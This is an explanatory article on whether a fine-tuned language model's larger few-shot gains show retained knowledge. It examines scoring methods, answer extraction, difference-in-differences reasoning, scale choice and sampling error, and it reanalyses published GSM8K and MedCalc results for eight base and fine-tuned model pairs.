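# Do larger few-shot gains after fine-tuning show that a language model has kept its knowledge?

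## What are few-shot gains, and what would it mean for knowledge to be retained?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write an answer, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that developers adjust during training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, including encyclopedias, books and websites. This stores a great deal of factual information in the weights.

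Fine-tuning trains the same model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. It typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for a task, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions and hold conversations, or to do one specialised job. Often they want the model to do a task well without any examples in the prompt, since long prompts cost money to process (Lee, Sohn and Lee, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, 2026). The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study, which may be a raw pretrained model or a chat model.

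Fine-tuned models sometimes do worse than their base models on questions outside the new training data, but they also sometimes improve more than their base models when the prompt includes a few worked examples. Whether that larger improvement shows that the model kept its old knowledge depends on what the prompts and scoring test.

### Benchmarks and prompts

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. MMLU is meant to measure what a model learned in pretraining, so it was designed for models that had not been trained on similar questions.

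A zero-shot prompt contains the question and no worked examples. In MMLU's layout, an astronomy question might look like this:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Jupiter
Answer:
```

A few-shot prompt puts some solved questions in front of the same item:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

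Which planet has the greatest mass?
A. Saturn
B. Earth
C. Jupiter
D. Neptune
Answer: C

Which star is nearest to the Sun?
A. Sirius
B. Vega
C. Betelgeuse
D. Proxima Centauri
Answer: D

Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Jupiter
Answer:
```

The solved questions show that the reply should be a single capital letter straight after "Answer:", but they contain nothing about Mercury's orbit. The examples don't change the model's weights. Brown and colleagues call this use of examples in-context learning. They left open whether a model learns a task from the examples or only recognises one from its training.

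A few-shot gain is a model's few-shot score minus its zero-shot score on the same questions. The largest GPT-3 model got about 37.7% on MMLU zero-shot and 43.9% with up to five examples, a gain of roughly six points on a test where guessing gives 25%. On TriviaQA, where the model had to answer trivia questions from memory, GPT-3 got 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more. These models are old, but they had not been fine-tuned, so their scores show that an ordinary pretrained model gains from examples too. One reason, according to Brown and colleagues, is that a zero-shot request can be "unfairly hard" because the wanted format is unclear. A person asked for a table of world records in the 200 metres would also have to guess what to put in it.

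### Two ways to score an answer

One method never lets the model write anything. The evaluator takes each permitted answer in turn and computes how probable the model makes it as a continuation of the prompt. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* of *m* tokens, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues set out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), the quantity is

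$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

The option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. If the options are phrases of different lengths, the sum tends to favour short ones, so evaluators often divide by length to correct for this. If the options are single letters, evaluators only need to compare four numbers.

In the other method, the model writes a response and a program searches it for an answer, such as a letter or a number on the last line. The readable-answer rate is the share of responses from which the program can extract an answer.

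Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives the correct letter, B, a probability of 5%, every other letter less than that, and the word "The" 60%. Probability scoring marks the question correct. If the model generates text instead, it will more likely begin "The planet closest to the Sun", and its mark will depend on whether the scoring program can find the answer in a sentence. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, by Hugging Face, which ran a public ranking of open models, describes a case where the right letter ranked highest among the four options but the model's most probable next word was "Zygote". Examples in the prompt make the model more likely to answer with a letter, so evaluators usually ran MMLU with five. The scoring rule also affected overall scores. LLaMA 65B, a 2023 model, got 63.6% when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the four letters and 48.8% when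 it compared the probabilities of the full answer texts.

Probability scoring can also mislead, because it returns a score even when all the permitted answers are very improbable. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice item and then asked them to forecast how many readers would get it right, choosing from five permitted numbers. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was an answer letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted item first. The five numbers together had a median probability of about one in a quadrillion. The scorer still rescaled these probabilities into a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts ranked right and wrong readers no better than chance, but they improved once the evaluators supplied the opening words of the reply.

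Text extraction can misread a model's answer. Some evaluators read only the first token of the reply, and *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this fails. The reply may open with words such as "I believe the answer is", so the first token isn't an answer choice, or it may open with a misleading letter, as in "A possible answer could be C", which is read as A. Searching more of the reply helps, but Biderman and colleagues point out that models format answers differently, and that without the extraction code and raw outputs it is hard to tell a wrong answer from a badly formatted one.

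Evaluators currently use both methods. On the higher-level mathematics questions in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), they compared option probabilities for models with public weights and used generated text for closed models, whose probabilities they could not see. Biderman and colleagues consider probability scoring better suited to base models that have had no training in following instructions, while generated text is closer to how people use a chat model. A comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version needs the same method for both, but the fairest method for one may not be the fairest for the other.

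### The four scores

Testing two models under two kinds of prompt gives four scores. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They asked for step-by-step reasoning and counted a problem as solved if any of twenty attempts was right. Their results for Llama 3 70B are below. The fine-tuned model's zero-shot score is calculated from the gap they report.

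| Llama 3 70B on GSM8K | Zero-shot | Few-shot (8 examples) | Few-shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90.8% | 95.4% | 4.6 points |
| Fine-tuned model | about 58.2% | 91.5% | about 33 points |

Without examples, the fine-tuned model scores far below its base model. With eight examples it nearly catches up, so its few-shot gain is larger by close to 29 points (the gain difference). This is an imperfect example of larger few-shot gains after fine-tuning, because Munjal and colleagues sampled the two models' attempts by different methods, which may account for some of the zero-shot gap, and because grade-school mathematics tests reasoning more than stored facts. They took the result as a sign that the fine-tuned models had come to rely on specific prompting patterns.

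### Storage, access and expression

An answer about Mercury could be marked wrong for at least three reasons. The fact may be missing from the weights. It may be there, but this prompt fails to bring it out. Or the model may name the right planet in a form that the scoring program cannot read.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can access it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the paper's terms, a model encodes a fact if it gives the right answer more than half the time on at least one prompt built from the original passage, cut off just before the answer. It knows the fact only if it passes the same threshold on each of four questions, which vary in wording and direction. Direction matters because a model may correctly say where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band when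 given the venue.

By this measure, the strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without writing out their reasoning before answering. An ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish these failures from facts the models never encoded. The test's makers acknowledge that it is better at showing that a fact is encoded than that it is not, since a model may store a fact that neither of their two prompts brings out.

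Other methods give similar results. In *Inside-Out* (2025), researchers trained a simple classifier to judge answers from a model's internal activity and compared it with measures that use only the model's output probabilities. Across three models, the researchers found more knowledge with the classifier, with an average relative gap of 40%. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues gave each of 16 models only the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on answers of two or more tokens. Because the cue reveals part of the answer, they ran separate checks before calling any such error a recall failure, meaning an error on a fact that the model encodes but does not produce.

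Worked examples show the full form an answer should take, which a first token hardly does. The solved questions about Jupiter and Proxima Centauri contain no part of the answer "Mercury", so leaked information does little to explain a correct reply to the last question. If adding examples to the prompt raises a score, the examples could be helping the model access the fact or just express an answer that was already available.

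Retained knowledge means information still stored in the weights after fine-tuning, whether or not an ordinary prompt brings it out. Loss of access means that the score falls although the information is still stored.

### Old knowledge and newly taught facts

Fine-tuning can also teach facts, which should be considered separately from those learned in pretraining. To separate them, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a small model on statements about the birthdays, universities and employers of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about the same people, which taught it how to answer but no new facts. A later round of fine-tuning introduced 20,000 people who weren't in the earlier data, so the model had to learn the facts as well.

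With real data, it is harder to separate old knowledge from new learning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) taught a model the identifier codes of terms in a biological database. Before training, the model already had 43 of the codes right. Over 20 passes through the training data, it got 24 of those 43 wrong at least once, and these errors came sooner for terms that were absent from the training data. An average over all the codes would combine the learning of new codes with the loss of old ones. The question about few-shot gains is whether the model still has the knowledge that the base model had stored before the fine-tuning under study.

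### The two readings

People who hold the retention reading distinguish between what a model stores and what it can access. Zheng and colleagues write this as an equation, "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge", where task alignment is the model's ability to apply its stored knowledge to a particular task. Fine-tuning may disrupt the alignment but leave the knowledge intact, which they call spurious forgetting. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) write in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* that "a loss of performance need not be a loss of knowledge", and add that accuracy measured at one point in training cannot show whether facts were erased or only hidden.

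The argument applied to the four scores is that the worked examples do not contain the tested facts, so if the fine-tuned model answers correctly after seeing the examples, the facts must have been in its weights all along. On this argument, the unusually large gain measures how much knowledge fine-tuning had made inaccessible without examples.

On the format reading, the gain is large because the zero-shot score was not a fair measure of knowledge. Fine-tuning had taught the model to answer in ways that did not suit the test, and the examples corrected the form of its answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a case that involved no few-shot examples. All twelve fine-tuned models showed a deficit on commonsense questions, of 3.0 percentage points, which looked like catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old abilities. When the researchers asked the same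 questions again in a constrained answer format, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points. Changing the grader can have a similar effect. When Munjal and colleagues scored Qwen3-14B on a harder mathematics test, its fine-tuned version trailed the base model by 10.8 points under the standard grader and by 0.8 under another that parsed mathematical notation differently.

Someone who holds the format reading can accept that the old facts survived, as they evidently did, at least in large part, in the commonsense case. But they deny that the larger gain is evidence of this, because a model that had lost many of its facts could show the same gain if its zero-shot answers were in the wrong form. Examples also don't always bring a fine-tuned model back to the level of its base model. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (2024) used prompts made of many example facts to estimate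 what models had stored, and the fine-tuned versions scored lower in almost all cases. That looks like real loss, but the estimate relies on a model's ability to use examples, and Lee and colleagues note that fine-tuning can weaken that ability too.

### What depends on the answer

If a low score after fine-tuning reflects erased knowledge, the remedy is to restore the knowledge or prevent its loss. One way is replay, which mixes old training data into the new. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, and that text generated by the model itself works as well when the original data is unavailable. If the test is at fault, replay is unnecessary, and a clearer prompt or a better extraction program would be enough. If the knowledge is stored but hard to reach, Calderon and colleagues recommend work on the later stages of training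 over more pretraining, because those stages can improve a model's use of what it already encodes.

Whether a model retains knowledge also matters when developers want to remove it. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular information from a model. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers trained a model to unlearn memorised news articles and found that it also got worse at general question answering. To repair this, they fine-tuned it on ordinary instruction data, which was unlikely to contain the articles. Its MMLU accuracy recovered, but so did its knowledge of the articles, so the researchers concluded that the information had stayed in the weights.

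## What does a larger few-shot gain measure?

Let $B_0$ and $B_k$ be the base model's accuracy with no examples and with *k* examples in the prompt, and let $F_0$ and $F_k$ be the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the same questions. In this notation, the gain difference is

$$D = (F_k - F_0) - (B_k - B_0)$$

Rearranging the four terms gives

$$D = (B_0 - F_0) - (B_k - F_k)$$

Here $B_0 - F_0$ is the fine-tuned model's shortfall without examples, and $B_k - F_k$ is its shortfall with them, so *D* is how much the examples narrow the gap between the two models. In Munjal and colleagues' tests of Llama 3 70B, the examples narrowed the gap from 32.6 points to 3.9.

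### How the gap can close

A gap between two scores can close from either side. These invented scores give the same *D*:

| | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | Fine-tuned, zero-shot | Fine-tuned, few-shot | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 70% | 72% | 40% | 68% | 26 points |
| Case B | 70% | 50% | 40% | 46% | 26 points |

In case A, the examples raise the fine-tuned model's score by 28 points, almost to the base model's level, as we would expect if it had kept its knowledge. In case B, the examples lower the base model's score by 20 points and raise the fine-tuned model's by only 6, which leaves it 24 points below the base model's zero-shot score. The fine-tuned model has recovered very little of its lost performance, but the gap between the models has shrunk from 30 points to 4, as in case A.

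Case B is less far-fetched than it may look, because examples do sometimes hurt. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.877 with no examples and 0.695 with one. (The score is F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned articles.)

Economists use the same formula, called difference-in-differences, to estimate the effect of a policy. They subtract the change in places that didn't adopt the policy from the change in places that did. This method assumes that, without the policy, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average, which is known as the parallel trends assumption (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020, *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*). For language models, the equivalent assumption is that a fine-tuned model with no hidden knowledge would have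 gained as much from the examples as its base model did. If that were true, any extra gain would be hidden knowledge coming back. But fine-tuning can also change how a model formats its answers or how well it uses examples. Either change would break the assumption, and the four scores are not enough to test whether it holds.

They also leave out which questions each model got right. In case A, the base model answers 70% of the questions correctly without examples and the fine-tuned model answers 68% correctly with them. As few as 38% of the questions could be in both sets, and the fine-tuned model would then get nearly half of the base model's correct answers wrong. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object to averages for this reason: knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They instead count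 how many questions switch from right to wrong during training and how many switch from wrong to right, but they caution that a switch from right to wrong may reflect only a loss of access to the knowledge.

Their study gave base models a few examples, to teach them the format, and gave instruction-tuned models none. This is a reasonable way to get a fair performance from each, but comparing their few-shot gains would require testing both kinds of model with and without examples.

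### Readable answers

When a program extracts the answers and counts unreadable ones as wrong, accuracy is the product of two things:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{readable-answer rate} \times \text{accuracy among readable answers}$$

Case A can arise from the readable-answer rate alone:

| | Readable-answer rate | Accuracy among readable answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, zero-shot | 87.5% | 80% | 70% |
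| Base, few-shot | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Fine-tuned, zero-shot | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned, few-shot | 85% | 80% | 68% |

Answers that the program can read are right 80% of the time, for both models and both prompts. The examples raise the share of readable answers by 35 points for the fine-tuned model and 2.5 points for the base model, so the fine-tuned model's accuracy rises by 26 points more (80% of the 32.5-point difference). If every answer had been readable, the same four accuracies would have meant that the fine-tuned model's answers themselves improved from 40% to 68% correct.

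The result can therefore depend on how unreadable answers are scored. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) marks them wrong. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes them from the score, which made little difference there because 99.9% of the answers were readable. In the table above, excluding them would make all four scores 80% and reduce *D* from 26 to zero.

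Dwivedi and Soni ran into this problem with Llama 3.3 70B. Their original extraction program gave the model an F1 of 0.796 with no examples and 0.256 with five. The program had failed to read 19.5% of the answers without examples and 76% with five, because the model had started to put its label inside a sentence of explanation. With a corrected program, the scores were 0.907 and 0.785, so the examples still lowered F1, but by about 12 points instead of 54. If this had been the base model in a comparison, the faulty program would have added about 42 points to *D*.

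One can split any model's few-shot gain into a format part and a content part. If *r* is the readable-answer rate and *a* the accuracy among readable answers,

$$r_k a_k - r_0 a_0 = \bar{a}\,(r_k - r_0) + \bar{r}\,(a_k - a_0),$$

where the bars mark averages of the zero-shot and few-shot values. In the table, the content part is zero for both models. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) makes a similar split for models that review and revise their own answers. Across 29 test settings, the format part accounted for nearly every large change in score. On MMLU, a new wording of the review instruction was enough to move the format part from a gain of 10.5 points to a loss of 1.0, because the longer instruction led to more answers that broke off before the final choice.

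A model's formatting can improve without its accuracy improving. *The Format Tax* (2026) compared ordinary generation with a method that blocks any token that would break the required format. With blocking, the share of validly formatted outputs rose from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy went from 57.3% to 55.7% when the grader accepted correct answers in any format. A grader that also required the correct format would probably have recorded a large improvement.

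Some researchers refuse to report a gain when too many of the baseline answers are unreadable to the program that extracts them. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models cope with compressed language, requires at least 95% to be readable, and 45 of its 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition did not meet that minimum. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, one small model's readable-answer rate was 49% at baseline and rose by 38.7 points under compression. Much of its apparent improvement therefore came from the extraction program working better on shorter answers.

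Accuracy among readable answers can overstate what a model knows, though, because the model may answer readably when a question is easy and ramble when it is hard. Suppose the fine-tuned model in the table did this without examples, and a careful reader could find correct answers in only 40% of its unreadable outputs. Its real zero-shot accuracy would then be 60%, not 80%. Since it gets at least 68% right with examples, some of its gain would be real.

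*Auditing the Judge* (2026) shows how much such exclusions can change a result. When Llama 3.1 8B attempted problems from the training portion of a mathematics benchmark, 8.6% of its solutions hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The error rate was 37.1% when these were counted as errors and 31.2% when they were dropped. Over a third of the cut-off problems still had no finished solution when the limit was tripled, so the lower figure covers only problems on which the model stops.

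A more cautious approach is to calculate the score twice, first counting every missing answer as wrong and then counting every missing answer as right. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) does this for 8,640 responses, of which 185 were cut off, and gets 83.5% and 85.6%. The range is narrow because so few answers are missing. It is much wider for the invented table, where the fine-tuned model's zero-shot accuracy could be anything from 40% to 90%, and *D* anything from −34 to 53.5.

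Another option is to keep only the questions that produced usable answers in every condition being compared, as *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) does in one of its checks on pairs of systems. The scores then cover the same questions. But at the rates in the table, between an eighth and a half of the questions would have usable answers in all four cells, and those might well be the easy ones.

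### Points, odds and ceilings

Suppose every answer is readable. Few-shot examples raise a base model's accuracy from 90% to 96% and its fine-tuned version's from 60% to 75%. The fine-tuned model gains 15 points and the base model gains 6, so *D* is 9. But the base model gains more when measured by the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Its odds go from 9 to 24, a factor of 2.67, while the fine-tuned model's go from 1.5 to 3, a factor of 2. The examples also eliminate 60% of the base model's errors and 37.5% of the fine-tuned model's.

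Either scale can be the right one, depending on the question. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) gives a simulated example in which a company offers mentoring to stop staff from quitting. Mentoring cuts quitting from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers. It helps the on-site workers far more in percentage points, but the remote workers more in log-odds. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should use percentage points. For a claim about an underlying quantity, such as job dissatisfaction or stored knowledge, the choice of scale depends on how that quantity translates into the measured outcome.

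Psychologists faced this problem decades ago in research on human forgetting. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a difference in response probabilities is only interesting for what it reveals about some underlying component, so researchers have to specify how that component maps onto the probability. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, describe a case where people study a word list either once or five times, and both groups' recall drops by the same number of percentage points over two days. If recall follows an S-shaped curve of the information in memory, the two groups have lost different amounts of information. On the curve they use for illustration, the gains in the 90-to-96 and 60-to-75 example are nearly equal, at 3.3 and 3.5 units, but no one knows the right curve for a language model.

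A rescaling that keeps scores in the same order can erase some differences in gain but not others. The sign of *D* stays the same under any such rescaling if the examples raise one model's score and lower the other's, or if the fine-tuned model trails without examples and leads with them. Case B meets the first condition, so its *D* is positive on any such scale, even though the fine-tuned model recovered so little. Case A meets neither condition, but its fine-tuned model still has the larger proportional gain in odds, which more than triple for that model and rise by a tenth for the base model. The same is true of the Llama 3 70B result, where the odds rise by a factor of 7.7 after fine-tuning and 2.1 before.

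Ceilings make the problem worse. A base model that scores 90% without examples can gain at most 10 points from them, so if its fine-tuned version gains 15, *D* is at least 5 however much the examples help the base model. Rohrer and Arslan show with simulated data how a ceiling alone can make two equal effects look different. Harder questions give the base model more room to improve, but Wagenmakers and colleagues regard ceilings as only one symptom of the scaling problem, which can also affect scores in the middle of the range.

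The parallel trends assumption has the same weakness. According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), if it holds for an outcome in its original units, it will generally fail for the logarithm of that outcome. Roth and Sant'Anna find that for a yes-or-no outcome, the choice of numbers to represent "yes" and "no" doesn't affect whether the assumption holds. This result covers changing the marks for right and wrong answers, but not converting the average accuracy into odds.

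### Correcting for guesses

On a test with *c* options, a model that knows nothing should get about 1/*c* of the questions right. The usual correction, which Harmon and colleagues use to estimate how much a model truly knew, assumes that it either knows an answer or picks one of the options at random:

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{c \times \text{accuracy} - 1}{c - 1}$$

This correction is the same as giving one mark for each right answer and subtracting 1/(*c* − 1) for each wrong one. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the correction multiplies *D* by *c*/(*c* − 1) and cannot change its sign. With four options, the 26 points in case A become 34.7.

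The exception comes from clipping, which sets negative corrected scores to zero. Harmon and colleagues clip because knowledge cannot be negative. Suppose few-shot examples raise a fine-tuned model's score from 10% to 30% and its base model's score from 70% to 85%. *D* is 5 points, or 6.7 after the correction without clipping. With clipping, the fine-tuned model goes from zero to 6.7% and the base model from 60% to 80%, so *D* becomes −13.3. However, a score as low as 10% on a four-option test usually suggests unreadable answers. These are not random guesses, so the correction was unsuitable for that model even without clipping.

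### Sampling error

*D* combines four measurements and picks up noise from each. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. With 500 questions, accuracies near 60% and four independent cells, the 95% interval extends on either side of *D* by

$$1.96 \sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.086,$$

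or about 8.6 points. A single accuracy under the same conditions has a margin of 4.3. To get *D* down to that margin would take 2,000 questions.

Both models answer the same questions under both prompts, so the cells are not independent. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty partly cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many model pairs and found that the difference between two models' scores on the same questions typically has about the same variance as one score alone, half what it would be if the scores were independent. *D* is one such difference minus another, so its margin in the example would be about 6.1 points if the two differences varied independently, and less if they rose and fell together.

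The simplest way to take account of this is to resample questions. Each resample draws 500 questions at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keeps all four results for each question drawn. Calculating *D* for a few thousand resamples and taking the middle 95% of the values gives an uncertainty range. Resampling each cell separately would lose the pairing. If a study asks each question in several wordings, the wordings should stay together too, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends, because answers to paraphrases of one question are not independent evidence. Questions about the same passage of text should also stay together. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he allowed for such groups.

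Resampling does not make confidence intervals from a small test reliable. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), standard 95% confidence intervals for one model's accuracy on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and resampled intervals were also too narrow. The paper recommends Bayesian methods for comparisons with fewer than a few hundred questions.

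Resampling questions also ignores variation from the choice and order of examples. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 500 questions per task with ten sets of examples, each in ten different orders. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 2.3 points when they changed the examples and about 2.0 when they only reordered them. If changing the examples affected the base and fine-tuned models independently, the choice of examples alone would give *D* a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. A careful comparison would give both models the same several sets of examples, each in several orders, and average the results.

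Adding more questions does not reduce this source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied evaluations in which one model grades text. Ignoring the choice of grader and prompt wording made standard errors an estimated 53–70% too small in two applications. As the dataset grew, the usual confidence intervals narrowed and missed the true value more often.

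Researchers who calculate *D* for many fine-tuned models are also more likely to find a large one by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models, compared every pair at the usual 5% threshold, and found at least one false difference in 19% of the runs. With six real models on 1,497 shared questions, five of the fifteen pairs seemed to differ, and three still did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

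## Where has the pattern been reported, and how solid are the reports?

Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 publish all four scores. Two print them in tables and a third plots them. Two others infer hidden knowledge from a fine-tuned model's recovery, but one gives no few-shot score for the base model and the other did not test a base model.

### Eight pairs of models on grade-school mathematics

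The clearest report of the pattern is by Munjal and colleagues, who tested eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions, from Qwen3-0.6B (600 million weights) to Kimi-K2 (a trillion). They gave the models the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, once with no examples and once with eight.

The score was Pass@20, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in twenty attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of being right, the chance of solving the problem is

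$$1 - (1 - p)^{20}.$$

Under pass@20, a model that answers each problem correctly one time in ten would get credit for about 88% of the problems. The score therefore measures whether the model can produce a right answer in 20 tries, which may be very different from how often a user would get one.

| GSM8K, Pass@20 (%) | Base, zero-shot → 8 examples | Fine-tuned, zero-shot → 8 examples | *D* (points) |
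|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 → 83.3 | 84.8 → 85.8 | 4.2 |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.5 → 93.3 | 72.0 → 90.1 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3B | 56.7 → 73.9 | 61.9 → 81.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 → 93.0 | 67.9 → 96.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 → 96.2 | 67.0 → 97.4 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 → 95.4 | 58.2 → 91.5 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 → 97.1 | 69.9 → 95.8 | 25.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 → 97.9 | 67.6 → 95.8 | 29.2 |

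The gain difference, *D*, is positive for all eight pairs and above 25 points for the five largest. Munjal and colleagues report the zero-shot drop for Llama 3 70B as "32.67%", but this figure is in percentage points (90.82 minus 58.15). The drop is 36% of the base model's score. For Kimi-K2, the fine-tuned model gains 28.2 points and the base model loses 1.0, but the base model could have gained at most 1.1 points.

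Munjal and colleagues attribute the gains to the fine-tuned models' reliance on prompting patterns, and suggest that the base models' reasoning is already active without examples. They do not say that examples uncover lost knowledge.

But the fine-tuned models' zero-shot scores are odd. Qwen3-0.6B solves 84.8% of the problems, while Kimi-K2, with more than a thousand times as many weights, solves 67.6%. The five largest models all score between 58% and 70%, below both Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM 3B. With eight examples, all five score above 91% and overtake both. The large models are unlikely to be worse at grade-school arithmetic, so something about the zero-shot test probably lowered their scores.

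### Different tests for the two kinds of model

One candidate is how the models made their twenty attempts. For base models, Munjal and colleagues used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts a separate attempt from each of the twenty most probable first tokens of the answer. Each attempt then continues by always picking the most probable next token.

The fine-tuned models instead sampled twenty answers at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable token. A token that is twice as likely to be picked as another at a temperature of 1 is about a million times (2^20) as likely at 0.05. Most of the twenty answers were probably near-copies of each other, so these models had little more than one real chance at each problem.

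This could produce a large *D* from two equally good models. Suppose that, on any problem, both models succeed on 60% of single attempts without examples and 95% with them. With twenty independent attempts per problem, the base model solves almost 100% of problems under both prompts. If the fine-tuned model's twenty attempts are all identical, it solves 60% without examples and 95% with them, so *D* is 35 points.

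Answer extraction also differed. For base models, a small language model extracted the first final answer from each output without being given the question. The fine-tuned models had to write their reasoning and answer into separate fields of a JSON object, and a software library repaired malformed objects. Munjal and colleagues don't report how often answers were readable, so readers can't tell how much of the zero-shot gap came from answers in the wrong field or objects the library couldn't repair. They leave a test with identical sampling to future work and make no claim about which part of instruction tuning causes the differences.

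Their results on Math-500, a set of 500 advanced problems, show how much the choice of grader can matter. The change of grader that nearly closed the gap between the two versions of Qwen3-14B also removed a 12.4-point gap for Qwen3-8B. The fine-tuned Kimi-K2 led its base model by 0.4 points under one grader and trailed by 0.4 under the other. Munjal and colleagues checked some answers by hand and found that one grader had rejected a correct "one quarter" because the model used a different typesetting command for the fraction. Both graders rejected a plain "C" where the answer key had the letter in brackets.

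The effect was largest on a set of problems rewritten to make memorised solutions fail, where the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B scored 39.8% under one grader and 68.1% under the other. That difference is about as large as the big differences in gain on GSM8K. But GSM8K's answers are plain numbers, which are easier to grade than formulas, so this fault probably matters less there.

### The same models on medical calculations

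Munjal and colleagues also ran the eight pairs on MedCalc, a benchmark of more than 1,000 clinical calculations, using one worked example instead of eight.

| MedCalc, Pass@20 (%) | Base, zero-shot → 1 example | Fine-tuned, zero-shot → 1 example | *D* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.7 → 52.1 | 30.4 → 57.0 | 17.3 |
| SmolLM 3B | 61.9 → 44.8 | 39.3 → 43.7 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3B | 62.1 → 46.4 | 28.9 → 34.6 | 21.3 |
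| Qwen3-8B | 52.1 → 72.4 | 56.8 → 67.8 | −9.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1 → 79.1 | 60.2 → 76.2 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.7 → 61.6 | 44.9 → 42.5 | −12.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.0 → 79.0 | 65.8 → 74.8 | −7.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.2 → 89.4 | 70.1 → 74.8 | −8.5 |

The pattern reverses here for half of the pairs, including the three largest. Llama 3 70B, the most prominent example on GSM8K, has the most negative *D*.

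The three largest positive values are calculated from base-model scores that look wrong. MedCalc has seven categories of calculation, and the zero-shot scores of the SmolLM and Llama 3B base models are identical to two decimal places in six of them, although different organisations built the two models. The one-example scores listed for the Qwen3-0.6B base model are identical in all seven categories to the zero-shot scores of the Qwen3-8B base model. Both matches suggest copying errors. Even if the scores are right, most of *D* for the two 3B pairs comes from the base model scoring lower with the example than without it. Qwen3-14B is therefore the only pair with a positive *D* and no obvious problem in its data.

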